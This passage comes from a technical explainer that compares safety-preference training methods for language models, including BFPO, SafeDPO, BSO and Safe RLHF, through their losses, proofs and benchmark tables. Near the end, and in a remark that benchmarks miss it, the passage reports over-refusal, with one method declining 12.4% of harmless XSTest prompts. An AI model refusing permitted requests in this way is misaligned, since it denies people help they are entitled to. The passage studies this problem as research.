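| Safe | Safe | 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 50 | The more helpful one |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −50 | The less helpful one |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | −100 | The safe one |

A margin of 100 means that the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about 10⁴³, from the reference model. The change per token is much smaller. If both answers are 200 tokens long, the margin reaches 100 when each token of the safe answer becomes 28% more likely on average and each token of the unsafe answer 22% less likely. Targets this large also easily reverse a reference model's preference for a harmful answer, which IPO can fail to do at a larger $\beta$.

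Training may stop well before the policy reaches such targets, in which case the targets mainly determine how much weight each pair gets. At the start, when every margin is 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is twice as large for a mixed pair as for a pair whose answers have the same safety label.

At this $\beta$, IPO's target is $1/(2\beta)$, which is also 50, so for two safe answers BFPO is the same as IPO trained on the helpfulness label. If only one answer is safe, BFPO's target is twice as large and always favours the safe answer. If both are unsafe, BFPO prefers the less helpful one.

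In the earlier example of a dangerous request with three possible answers, the policy that only just met the limit on average cost still gave full instructions 36% of the time. Fitting BFPO's targets to the same three answers, with equal weight on each pair and $\beta = 0.1$, gives the general answer a probability of about 98%, the refusal 2% and the instructions roughly one in 70,000. Because a safety label is only a yes or no, the refusal gets no extra credit for being even safer than the general answer.

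### The reward behind the loss

Zhang and colleagues derive the loss from reinforcement learning with a combined reward, which they assume is a product:

$$g(y) = \big(p_{\text{safe}}(y) + E\big)\big(p_{\text{help}}(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that an annotator would call the answer safe, and $p_{\text{help}}$ is the probability that the answer would beat another of the policy's answers on helpfulness. $E$ is the average safety of the policy's answers to the prompt.

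The BFPO paper bases its choice of a product on the reward Meta used to train its Llama 2 chat models. That reward is the safety score if the score is low or the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The paper argues that multiplying the two scores approximates this rule, because maximising a product has the same effect as maximising the smaller factor. This is not true in general. For example, 1 × 7 is greater than 2 × 3, although its smaller factor is lower. The product is therefore best read as a design choice.

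The proof begins with the usual closed-form solution, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(g/\beta)$. Under that policy, the margin $h$ between any two answers equals the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$, so $\pi^*$ minimises the squared error between $h$ and that scaled difference. The true $g$ is unknown, and estimating it would take many annotators per answer, so Zhang and colleagues replace the reward difference with $t$, which needs only one set of labels. When they expand both squares, the $h^2$ terms are identical, and the terms in which $h$ multiplies the target match after averaging over the labels and the other answer in the pair. A single pair's target may be far from the true reward difference, but the errors cancel over many pairs.

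This version of the theorem has $\alpha = 0$, which doesn't produce the intended ranking. An answer that everyone calls unsafe has a reward of $E(p_{\text{help}} + \frac12)$, which rises with helpfulness, so a detailed guide to buying heroin would beat a vague one. The general version of the proof, in the appendix, changes the first factor to $p_{\text{safe}} + E - 2\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the rewards are

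$$g(y) = \begin{cases} E\,\big(p_{\text{help}}(y)+\tfrac12\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\ -(1-E)\,\big(p_{\text{help}}(y)+\tfrac12\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

If half the policy's answers are safe, a safe answer that beats 90% of the others on helpfulness gets 0.7, and one that beats 10% gets 0.3. Unsafe answers at the same helpfulness levels get −0.7 and −0.3. These scores produce the ranking in the heroin example.

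The equivalence relies on conditions that the training doesn't meet, so the theorem explains where the targets come from but doesn't guarantee what a trained model will do. The theorem assumes that both answers are sampled from the policy being trained, whereas BFPO trains on stored answers. The proof also drops terms that don't contain $h$, which is valid only if the distribution of answers stays fixed. The averaging step assumes that an answer's safety is unrelated to whether it wins on helpfulness, yet on dangerous prompts the unsafe answer is often the more helpful one. For example, suppose four answers are equally likely and the two most helpful are unsafe. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss and the reward rank the answers in the same order, but the gaps between answers with the same safety label are twice as large under the loss.

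This is a multi-objective reward in which $\alpha$ and the other constants fix the trade-off in advance, and it has no equivalent of the cost limit in Safe RLHF. A developer who needs average harm below a given level has to train a model, measure its harm, and try another $\alpha$ if it is too high. But the exact solution is in one respect stricter than an expected-cost constraint. When annotators agree about safety, every safe answer has a reward at least 0.5 higher than every unsafe one. At $\beta = 0.01$ this multiplies the odds in favour of the safe answer by at least $e^{50}$, so very safe answers to one prompt can't compensate for harmful answers to another.

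### The four-action test

Zhang and colleagues first tested the loss without a language model, on a problem with four actions, A to D, listed from most to least helpful. A and C are safe and B and D are unsafe, so the intended ranking is A, C, D, B. They trained a policy with one adjustable number per action for 1,800 steps and repeated each run five times. BFPO recovered the intended order, while DPO and IPO ranked the actions A, B, C, D.

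The test confirms that the targets are consistent enough to produce the ranking. It reveals little about DPO and IPO, because they received only the helpfulness labels, which don't indicate that B was unsafe. The test also used $\beta = 1$, a much weaker setting than the one used for language models. If the reference model gives every action the same probability, the exact optimum is 41% for A, 32% for C, 15% for D and 12% for B, so the policy would still choose an unsafe action more than a quarter of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the combined probability of the unsafe actions would be below 0.01%.

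### Mixing helpful and safe data

The main experiment used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on general conversations and safety data, then trained it on 30,000 helpfulness pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They treated every UltraFeedback answer as safe. To save computation, they updated only one layer in each block of the network.

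The BFPO paper compared its method with DPO trained on helpfulness data alone and on safety data alone, and with DPO and IPO trained on a plain mixture of the two. In the mixture, the preferred answer was the more helpful one for helpfulness data and the safer one for safety data. The reinforcement-learning baseline, MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning), used PPO.

In the table, helpfulness is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. Generative safety is the share of answers that a classifier from the HarmBench project labels harmless, on four sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful or toxic text. Discriminative safety is the average score on 12 tests of bias, ethics and toxicity, in which the model mostly chooses between given answers. The last column averages the two safety scores.

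| Training | Helpfulness | Discriminative safety | Generative safety | Average safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, helpful data | 10.99 | 59.05 | 62.94 | 60.99 |
| DPO, safety data | 4.34 | 56.42 | 96.91 | 76.66 |
| DPO, both | 14.71 | 58.35 | 39.71 | 49.03 |
| IPO, both | 13.15 | 58.41 | 89.76 | 74.09 |
| MORL (PPO) | 10.83 | 58.54 | 64.88 | 61.71 |
| BFPO, both | 13.33 | 59.09 | 95.24 | 77.16 |

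DPO on safety data alone produced a safe model that was much less helpful. Adding helpfulness data restored helpfulness but cut the share of harmless answers on AdvBench from 100% to 4%. In one example, the model trained on both listed types of Python loop when asked for a code snippet, and when asked whether cocaine or heroin felt better, it compared their effects. Zhang and colleagues think that training on a plain mixture tends to favour one goal, here helpfulness, and that the right proportions are hard to find.

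Although half its preference pairs were about safety, the mixed-data model was even less safe than the model trained on helpful data alone. The helpful-data model is the released Zephyr-7b-beta, which other developers trained, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

Later work also found that mixing labels can make DPO less safe. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on an even mix of the helpfulness and safety preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF. They started from Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. For both models, the attack success rate rose on six of seven safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, it rose from 7.5% to 15.6% for Llama and from 13.8% to 18.7% for Qwen.

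The helpfulness and safety labels can conflict over the same pair. If a mixed pair appears once with the unsafe answer as the winner and once with the safe one, the sum of the two DPO losses is lowest at a margin of zero, where the policy keeps whatever preference the reference model had. For Llama, DPO on the safety labels alone lowered the attack success rate on six of the seven benchmarks, which fits the explanation that conflicting labels cause harm. For Qwen it raised the rate on four of them, so conflicting labels can't be the only problem.

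DPO's results also vary greatly between set-ups. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports a 45.2% safety rate on AdvBench for a Mistral-7B model trained by DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer answer as the winner. The safety-only model that Zhang and colleagues trained reached 100%, but the two studies used different judges and training recipes.

### How much the safety labels add

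BFPO's generative safety score was 55.5 points higher than that of DPO on the same mixture, but IPO, which has no special targets, accounts for 50 of those points. IPO was also about as helpful as BFPO. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore came with the change to a squared loss. (Other studies have found IPO less successful.)

The remaining 5.5 points may not all come from BFPO's targets either, because BFPO also changes how batches are sampled. Each training step uses equal numbers of pairs from the helpful and safety datasets, instead of drawing them at random from the combined data. Zhang and colleagues tested this balanced sampling and the shift $\alpha$ by removing them.

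| Method | Helpfulness | Generative safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPO on the plain mixture | 13.15 | 89.76 |
| BFPO, $\alpha = 0$, random batches | 15.59 | 88.76 |
| BFPO, $\alpha = 0$, balanced batches | 12.76 | 92.87 |
| BFPO, $\alpha = 0.5$, balanced batches | 13.33 | 95.24 |

With random batches and no shift, BFPO was slightly less safe than IPO but more helpful. Balanced batches then added 4.1 points of safety, and the shift added 2.4. Zhang and colleagues didn't try IPO with balanced batches, which would have separated the effect of the targets from that of the sampling. When they used LoRA to train models with both methods, BFPO's lead in generative safety was only 0.8 points (94.73 against 93.97), and both models were much less helpful.

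They also varied $\alpha$ with balanced batches:

| $\alpha$ | Targets $t$, in the order of the first table | Helpfulness | Generative safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.4, 0.9, −0.1, −0.6 | 13.61 | 87.39 |
| 0.3 | 1.2, 0.7, −0.3, −0.8 | 14.06 | 91.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.0, 0.5, −0.5, −1.0 | 13.33 | 95.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.8, 0.3, −0.7, −1.2 | 9.01 | 96.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.6, 0.1, −0.9, −1.4 | 7.21 | 96.66 |

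Raising $\alpha$ makes the model safer and, above 0.5, much less helpful. Helpfulness falls because the second target, which applies to all the UltraFeedback pairs, is only a fifth of its usual size at $\alpha = 0.9$, so those pairs have little influence. In practice, $\alpha$ controls how cautious a BFPO model is, much as the cost limit does in Safe RLHF.

The model with $\alpha = 0$ breaks the pattern, because its generative safety of 92.87 is higher than the scores at 0.1 and 0.3 when it should be the lowest. Chance differences between training runs could explain this, and if they amount to several points, BFPO's lead over IPO could also be partly chance. The tables don't include the spread over repeated runs.

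The coefficient $\beta$ mattered more than $\alpha$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 cut generative safety from 95.24 to 81.45 and helpfulness from 13.33 to 6.40. A larger $\beta$ makes every target smaller, and Zhang and colleagues note that the learning rate and the number of steps would then need adjusting.

### Red-teaming data for Zephyr

Zhang and colleagues also used BFPO to make an already trained model safer. They gave Zephyr-7b-beta 9,000 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and sampled two answers to each. The HarmBench classifier labelled the answers for safety, and they kept the roughly 1,500 prompts that had produced harmful ones. A ranking model, PairRM, then chose the more helpful answer in each pair. No human labelled anything at this stage, and training took about ten minutes on four A100 GPUs.

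| Training | Helpfulness | Generative safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.99 | 62.94 |
| DPO | 13.07 | 74.39 |
| IPO | 13.74 | 72.82 |
| MORL (PPO) | 12.56 | 65.02 |
| BFPO | 14.41 | 88.79 |

(The helpfulness scores are from the paper's full results. Its summary table gives 13.07 for all three baselines.)

This is better evidence for BFPO's targets than the Mistral experiment. IPO did no better than DPO here, so the squared loss alone doesn't explain BFPO's result, and there was no second dataset to balance. All the answers came from the model being trained, which Wang and colleagues found makes DPO safer too. The weakness is that the same classifier labelled the training answers and scored the test. BFPO's targets depend directly on those labels, so it may have learned some of the classifier's mistakes.

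### The comparison with Beaver and Llama 2

The claim that BFPO matches reinforcement learning on safety relies mainly on two released models, Beaver-v3 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

| Model | Starting point | Helpfulness | Discriminative safety | Generative safety | Average safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beaver-v3 | LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 52.38 | 91.23 | 71.80 |
| Llama 2 chat | Llama 2 7B | 7.60 | 51.38 | 96.21 | 73.80 |
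| BFPO | Mistral-7B | 13.33 | 59.09 | 95.24 | 77.16 |

BFPO has the highest average, but its lead over Llama 2 comes entirely from the discriminative tests. On prompts designed to elicit harmful text, Llama 2 was slightly safer. The discriminative score seems to depend mostly on the base model. Zephyr, which has the same base as BFPO, scored 59.05 after preference training on helpful data alone, and every method in the Mistral experiment scored between 56 and 60. One of the 12 tests, WinoGrande, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, which has little to do with safety.

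CrowS-Pairs, another of the tests, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. A higher score therefore means more bias, but the average counts it as better. BFPO scored 65.8 and Beaver 56.2. Reversing the scale would cut BFPO's discriminative lead over Beaver from 6.7 points to 5.1.

BFPO beats Beaver on all four generative tests, and by a wide margin on helpfulness. But BFPO started from Mistral-7B, a newer and stronger base model than Beaver's LLaMA-7B, and it was also trained on general helpfulness data from UltraFeedback that Beaver didn't have. The comparison shows that a supervised loss can produce a model about as safe as these two, but not which method would do better with the same base model and data.

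Only the MORL baseline started from the same pre-trained model as BFPO, and it is a poor substitute for Safe RLHF. It had no cost model, limit or multiplier, and it scored both helpfulness and harmlessness with ArmoRM, a public reward model not trained on answers from the model being tested. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ArmoRM's scores for good and bad answers were too similar for PPO to learn from. Xu and colleagues, who trained a reward model on safety data, got safety rates above 99% with PPO. The full results also list identical scores for the MORL models trained from Mistral and Zephyr on three of the four generative tests, which suggests a copying error.

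The saving in computation is more convincing. BFPO's preference stage took about 6 hours on four processors, or 24 processor-hours, while Beaver's three rounds of 10 to 20 hours on eight processors took 240 to 480. The saving in human work is smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues commissioned no new labels for Mistral, but the PKU-SafeRLHF labels came from the group that built Beaver, so BFPO benefits from annotation that someone else had paid for. Their efficiency table also lists 30,000 training examples for BFPO but leaves out the 30,000 helpfulness pairs.

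None of the 17 benchmarks in the appendix measures over-refusal. A model that refused ordinary instructions would score poorly on AlpacaEval, and such refusals probably explain part of the low score for DPO trained on safety data alone. But AlpacaEval isn't designed to test harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, so BFPO's 95% generative safety may have come with over-refusal that these benchmarks don't detect.

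### Safe RLHF from the same starting models

Niu and colleagues provide the missing comparison of BFPO and Safe RLHF, starting both from the same models. Their own method, null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO), also uses reinforcement learning. It samples new answers and rewards those that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, approves. Before applying each update, it removes the part that would alter how the network processes ordinary questions about maths, code and common sense. NSPO sets no limit on harm, despite the word "constrained" in its name.

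The first three scores are attack success rates, so lower is better. The last two measure general ability, and higher is better.

| Starting model | Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | ALERT | AlpacaEval | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 7.5 | 34.2 | 3.8 | 96.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Safe RLHF | 41.3 | 44.8 | 13.7 | 52.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 7.2 | 97.2 | 28.1 |
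| Llama3-8B-Instruct | NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 1.0 | 93.2 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 13.8 | 41.9 | 8.6 | 94.4 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Safe RLHF | 32.3 | 38.0 | 15.2 | 57.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 5.8 | 95.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 0.8 | 94.3 | 75.1 |

BFPO was safer than Safe RLHF on all seven safety benchmarks for both Llama and Qwen, and it preserved general ability far better. On Qwen, it was also safer than MoCAN and PeCAN, which use DPO with a constraint, on every benchmark. On Llama, the comparison with those two was mixed.

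However, Safe RLHF's results are too poor to settle the question. It made Llama less safe on all seven benchmarks and Qwen less safe on five, and it sharply cut both models' maths scores. Since the method is meant to make models safer, something probably went wrong in these runs. Niu and colleagues used the official scripts, but Dai and colleagues developed the method on Alpaca-7B, which is much less safe. The scripts' settings may therefore not suit models that already refuse most harmful requests. BFPO's training mixture also included general data, which would help the models keep their abilities.

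NSPO had lower attack success rates than BFPO on six of the seven benchmarks for Llama and on all seven for Qwen, using only 40% of the PKU-SafeRLHF data. Niu and colleagues designed NSPO, so they had more reason to tune it than the methods they compared it with. Even so, the results suggest that Safe RLHF's failure here does not reflect a problem with reinforcement learning in general, and that sampling new answers can beat a supervised loss when the safety reward is good enough.

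## SafeDPO, reordering pairs by their safety labels

BFPO turns the safety labels on a pair into a numerical target. SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues developed at LG AI Research, uses the same labels more simply, to choose which answer counts as the winner, and then applies ordinary DPO. Its goal is the hard constraint that every unsafe answer must have probability zero, which is stricter than the limit on average cost that C-DPO, SACPO and similar methods combine with DPO.

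### An infinite penalty

Kim and colleagues build the constraint into the reward. A safe answer keeps its helpfulness reward $r$, and an unsafe one gets minus infinity. The algebra behind DPO then gives the best policy, and because $\exp(-\infty)$ is zero, unsafe answers vanish from it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

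This is the policy that ordinary DPO would reach, with the unsafe answers deleted and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to one.

In the earlier example of a dangerous request, the reference model gives full instructions 50% of the time, general information with a warning 30% of the time, and a refusal 20% of the time. The rewards for these answers are 3, 2 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the hard constraint changes the probabilities to 0%, 92% and 8%. A penalty on average cost either left full instructions common or, with a larger multiplier, made refusal the most likely answer. The hard constraint avoids both outcomes because it ignores how far a safe answer's cost is below the threshold.

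### Keep, swap or drop

Training towards this policy with DPO would require preference labels that reflect the new reward. Nobody collects such labels, but they can be constructed from helpfulness and safety labels. If both answers are safe, SafeDPO keeps the helpfulness label. If only one is safe, SafeDPO labels it as preferred, because its reward is infinitely higher. If both are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair.

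The table applies the rule to four pairs from the same example. It adds a fourth answer, a vague hint at the dangerous method, which is unsafe and less helpful than the general information.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Rule | Winner in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General information (safe) | Refusal (safe) | Keep | General information |
| General information (safe) | Vague hint (unsafe) | Keep | General information |
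| Full instructions (unsafe) | General information (safe) | Swap | General information |
| Full instructions (unsafe) | Vague hint (unsafe) | Drop | None |

BFPO treats the first three pairs in the same way, but in the last it favours the vague hint.

In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Kim and colleagues kept pairs with two unsafe answers in their helpfulness order, so training would have favored the full instructions over the hint. The 2026 version drops these pairs, but the ablation results, human ratings and training times are identical in both versions, so it is unclear which rule produced them.

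### The safety margin

Swapping affects only the direction in which a pair pushes the policy. To make mixed pairs push harder, Kim and colleagues subtract a constant $\Delta$, the safety margin, inside the loss. With $h$ as the log-ratio margin of the new winner over the new loser, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(\beta h) & \text{if both answers are safe} \\ -\log\sigma(\beta h - \Delta) & \text{if only the winner is safe}\end{cases}$$

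A mixed pair then has a gradient weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\Delta - \beta h)$. The table shows this weight as a fraction of its maximum, $\beta$, using the main experiments' settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 10$.

| Log-ratio margin | Two safe answers | Mixed pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | 50% | 99.995% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 50% |
| 150 | 0.00003% | 0.7% |

A mixed pair keeps at least half its maximum weight until its log-ratio margin reaches 100, which happens to be BFPO's target for such pairs. At the start of training, it has twice the weight of a pair of safe answers, the same ratio as in BFPO. Above 100, BFPO lowers the margin back toward its target, while SafeDPO keeps raising it with decreasing weight.

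Kim and colleagues found that $\Delta = 50$ made the model less helpful, and they recommend values up to 10. They attribute this to the weight staying near its maximum, so that training keeps pushing the unsafe answer down at full strength. Rafailov and colleagues had seen models degenerate under updates of this kind. But with $\Delta = 10$, the weight also stays above 99% until the log-ratio margin passes 50, so the two settings give almost the same updates early on. If the explanation is right, the loss of helpfulness must come from pairs whose margins go well beyond 50.

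### What the proofs establish

The first proof is that the infinite penalty has the same solution as the hard constraint. It assumes that, for every prompt, the reference model gives safe answers a total probability of at least some fixed $\delta$. This is a mild condition because a refusal normally counts as safe. Kim and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with a finite one, $C$, and show that the total probability of unsafe answers falls below $\varepsilon$ once

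$$C \ge (r_{\max}-r_{\min}) + \beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose rewards span 10 points, $\beta$ is 0.1 and only 1% of the reference model's answers are safe. A penalty of 11.8 is enough to keep unsafe answers below one in a million. If the safe share were $10^{-20}$, a penalty of about 16 would be enough. The assumption therefore matters little, and in the ideal solution a moderate penalty has almost the same effect as an infinite one.

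The second proof is meant to show that the reordered data give the same loss as labels based on the new reward, but it has a gap. When both answers are unsafe, both rewards are minus infinity, so their difference is undefined. Kim and colleagues argue that such pairs contribute nothing because the optimal policy never gives unsafe answers, but the answers in the dataset don't come from that policy. Dropping the pairs is a convention, and the 2025 version of the paper claimed the same equivalence while keeping them.

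Dropping pairs with two unsafe answers does no harm in theory if other pairs compare each unsafe answer with a safe one, but real datasets often lack those comparisons. If the reference model answers a prompt harmfully 95% of the time, two independent answers are both unsafe in 90% of cases and mixed in 9.5%. SafeDPO therefore discards pairs most often on the prompts where the model most needs correcting, and for those prompts it relies on what the model learns from others. Pairs with two unsafe answers also far outnumbered mixed pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF's data.

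Kim and colleagues also prove that $\Delta$ doesn't change the optimal policy, but this is true only because a mixed pair has no finite optimum. After the swap, the safe answer is always the preferred one, so for any value of $\Delta$ the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio margin grows and reaches zero only at infinity. The 2025 proof uses this in its last step, $\infty + \Delta = \infty$.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had identified this behaviour as a flaw in DPO, because labels that always favour one answer make the KL penalty ineffective. SafeDPO makes use of it, because it aims to give unsafe answers zero probability. But the loss doesn't control which answers gain that probability, and training stops long before the unsafe answers reach zero (after three passes through the data in these experiments). The trained model's answers depend on how far the log-ratio margins have moved by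 then, which $\Delta$ directly affects.

For the same reason, Kim and colleagues are wrong to state that the recipe keeps its guarantees with other losses of the same family, including IPO's, though they leave the IPO version to future work. IPO's squared loss has a finite target. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 5 without the safety margin and 105 with $\Delta = 10$. Unsafe answers would therefore keep a positive probability, and $\Delta$ would change the optimum.

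### BSO's finite penalty

In SafeDPO, $\Delta$ is an addition that the theory merely permits. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive it. Their method, Bregman safety optimisation, subtracts a finite penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe answer. Let $u(y)$ be 1 if an answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Under the best policy, the log-ratio margin of the more helpful answer over the less helpful one satisfies

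$$\beta h = r(y_w) - r(y_l) - C\,\big[u(y_w)-u(y_l)\big]$$

Adding the penalty back to $\beta h$ gives the helpfulness gap, which the Bradley-Terry formula relates to annotators' choices. A developer can therefore fit the helpfulness labels as annotators gave them, using the loss $-\log\sigma\big(\beta h + C[u(y_w)-u(y_l)]\big)$. When the winner is safe and the loser unsafe, this loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta h - C)$, which is SafeDPO's loss with $\Delta = C$.

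The penalty $C$, unlike $\Delta$, changes the solution. In the example of the dangerous request, with $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the full instructions 17% of the time if $C$ is 3 and about 0.02% of the time if $C$ is 10.

Nguyen and colleagues then generalise the loss by comparing two ratios. The first comes from the annotators. It is the probability that they would prefer the loser divided by the probability that they would prefer the winner. The second comes from the policy:

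$$\rho = \exp\!\Big(-\beta h - C\,\big[u(y_w)-u(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

In the example, annotators prefer the full instructions to the general information 73% of the time, so the annotators' ratio is 0.27/0.73, or 0.37. With $C = 3$, the optimal policy has a margin $h$ of 1 − 3 = −2 for the instructions, and $\rho$ is $\exp(2-3)$, which is also 0.37. If the two ratios are equal for every possible pair, the policy is the optimal one.

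To measure how far apart the ratios are, BSO uses a Bregman divergence. Take any convex curve $\phi$, draw its tangent at the policy's ratio, and measure how far the curve lies above the tangent at the annotators' ratio. The distance is zero only when the ratios are equal. The annotators' ratio is unknown for any single pair, but it drops out of the average over many labels. Weighting a pair by that ratio is the same as reading the pair with its label reversed, and reversing a pair turns $\rho$ into $1/\rho$. The resulting loss contains only the policy's ratio:

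$$L_\phi = \phi'(\rho)\,\rho - \phi(\rho) - \phi'(1/\rho)$$

One choice of $\phi$ gives $\log(1+\rho)$, the SafeDPO loss. Its gradient weight, $\rho/(1+\rho)$, can't exceed 1 however badly the policy ranks a pair. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a loss with the gradient weight $(\rho^{1+a}+\rho^{-a})/4$, which starts at the same value for two safe answers but keeps growing for mixed pairs. The exponent $a$ (written $\lambda$ in the paper) controls how fast the weight grows.

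### Why the guarantee does not survive the swap

Nguyen and colleagues prove that minimising this divergence recovers the optimal safe policy for any finite $C$. Their proof assumes the original helpfulness labels, but they don't train on those labels. A large $C$ makes training numerically unstable, so they first swap and drop pairs as SafeDPO does, then use a moderate $C$ in the loss. They reason that a large penalty would reverse every preference for an unsafe answer anyway.

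A finite penalty leaves a finite margin, but the swap makes the safe answer win every time. The annotators' ratio for a mixed pair is then zero, which no finite margin can fit. The logistic version of the loss gives SafeDPO again, and $C$ no longer affects the optimum.

The curve that Nguyen and colleagues prefer causes a further problem. Up to a constant, its loss is $\rho^{1+a}/(4(1+a)) - \rho^{-a}/(4a)$, which falls without limit as $\rho$ approaches zero, so no best policy exists. The gradient weight also rises again once the policy has separated a pair well. At their chosen setting, $a = 0.2$, the weight is 0.5 when $\rho$ is 1, falls to a minimum of 0.38, and rises to about 14 when $\rho$ is $e^{-20}$. In the original data, labels favouring the unsafe answer would counteract this separation, but the swap removes them.

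The early weights are even more extreme. In the main runs $C$ is 30, so a mixed pair starts with $\rho = e^{30}$ and a weight of about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for a pair of safe answers. Clipping the gradient limits the size of each step but not the mixed pair's share of it. Unless the code also caps the weights, pairs of safe answers that share a batch with a mixed pair have almost no influence early in training.

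Kim and colleagues had in effect already tested the loss without the swap. In one ablation, they added $\Delta$ to DPO on the original helpfulness labels, which gives exactly the logistic BSO loss with $C = \Delta$. At $\Delta = 10$, the trained model's harmless ratio was 51.6%, compared with 97.2% for SafeDPO. A pair with an unsafe winner starts with about 0.005% of the maximum weight, so it does nothing to make its harmful answer less likely. In theory, other annotators' labels for the same pair would make that answer less likely, but the dataset has only one label per pair. SafeDPO therefore needs the swap to work, even though the swap invalidates BSO's guarantee.

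Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. They report that it was safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on both, though by less on Llama. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4, gave the same ranking on Llama. The lead depended on careful tuning. On Qwen, they tried eight values of $C$ from 5 to 50. The best trade-off was at 30, where BSO was only slightly safer than SafeDPO, and performance fell from 40 upward. Of six values of $a$, 0.2 was best, and both safety and helpfulness collapsed at 0.6 and 1.0, as one would expect from a loss with no lower bound. They used the same reward and cost models for this tuning and for scoring the main comparison. None of the tests measured over-refusal.

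### SafeDPO against Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues provide the closest comparison so far between a supervised loss and the full constrained method. They fine-tuned one Alpaca-7B model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, then trained separate copies of it with SafeDPO, three versions of ordinary DPO, and Safe RLHF. For Safe RLHF, they used the official code and published settings, except for a smaller batch size to save memory. They ran it for one round on the fixed dataset, without the new prompts and labels that Dai and colleagues added in later rounds. For SACPO and P-SACPO, they used the released models.

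| Model | Harmless ratio, cost model | Harmless ratio, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, reward model | Helpfulness, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned only | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10.00 | 4.32 |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.52 | 6.69 |
| DPO on pairs with a safe winner | 49.7% | 58.7% | 9.08 | 5.43 |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.80 | 7.59 |
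| P-SACPO | 85.5% | 94.1% | 3.88 | 7.69 |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.23 | 7.68 |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 4.61 | 8.14 |

SafeDPO was the safest model according to both judges, and at least as helpful as the other safety-trained models, although Safe RLHF scored well ahead on helpfulness under the older Beaver reward model. Kim and colleagues also trained MoCAN and PeCAN using those methods' official code. The safest MoCAN model had a harmless ratio of only 49.8%, and the safest PeCAN model reached 90.6% with a helpfulness score of 0.61.

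The next table shows the differences between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF with their estimated standard errors. A difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. The table includes ratings by five people, who judged two answers from each model to each of 100 questions, and XSTest results judged by GPT-5.1. The first two standard errors are based on the number of prompts on which only one of the two models was safe. The others assume that all answers are independent.

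| Measure | SafeDPO | Safe RLHF | Difference, in points | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless ratio, cost model (798 prompts) | 96.9% | 89.0% | +7.9 | 1.1 |
| Harmless ratio, GPT-4 (798 prompts) | 100% | 96.6% | +3.4 | 0.6 |
| Safe according to people (200 answers) | 94.3% | 93.2% | +1.1 | 2.4 |
| Helpful according to people (200 answers) | 49.9% | 49.7% | +0.2 | 5.0 |
| XSTest harmless ratio (200 unsafe prompts) | 100% | 84.5% | +15.5 | 2.6 |
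| XSTest over-refusal (250 safe prompts) | 12.4% | 3.2% | +9.2 | 2.4 |

Both automatic judges rated SafeDPO safer than Safe RLHF on the main test. The cost model classified only SafeDPO's answer as safe on 72 prompts, and only Safe RLHF's on 9. With GPT-4 as the judge, the counts were 27 and 0.

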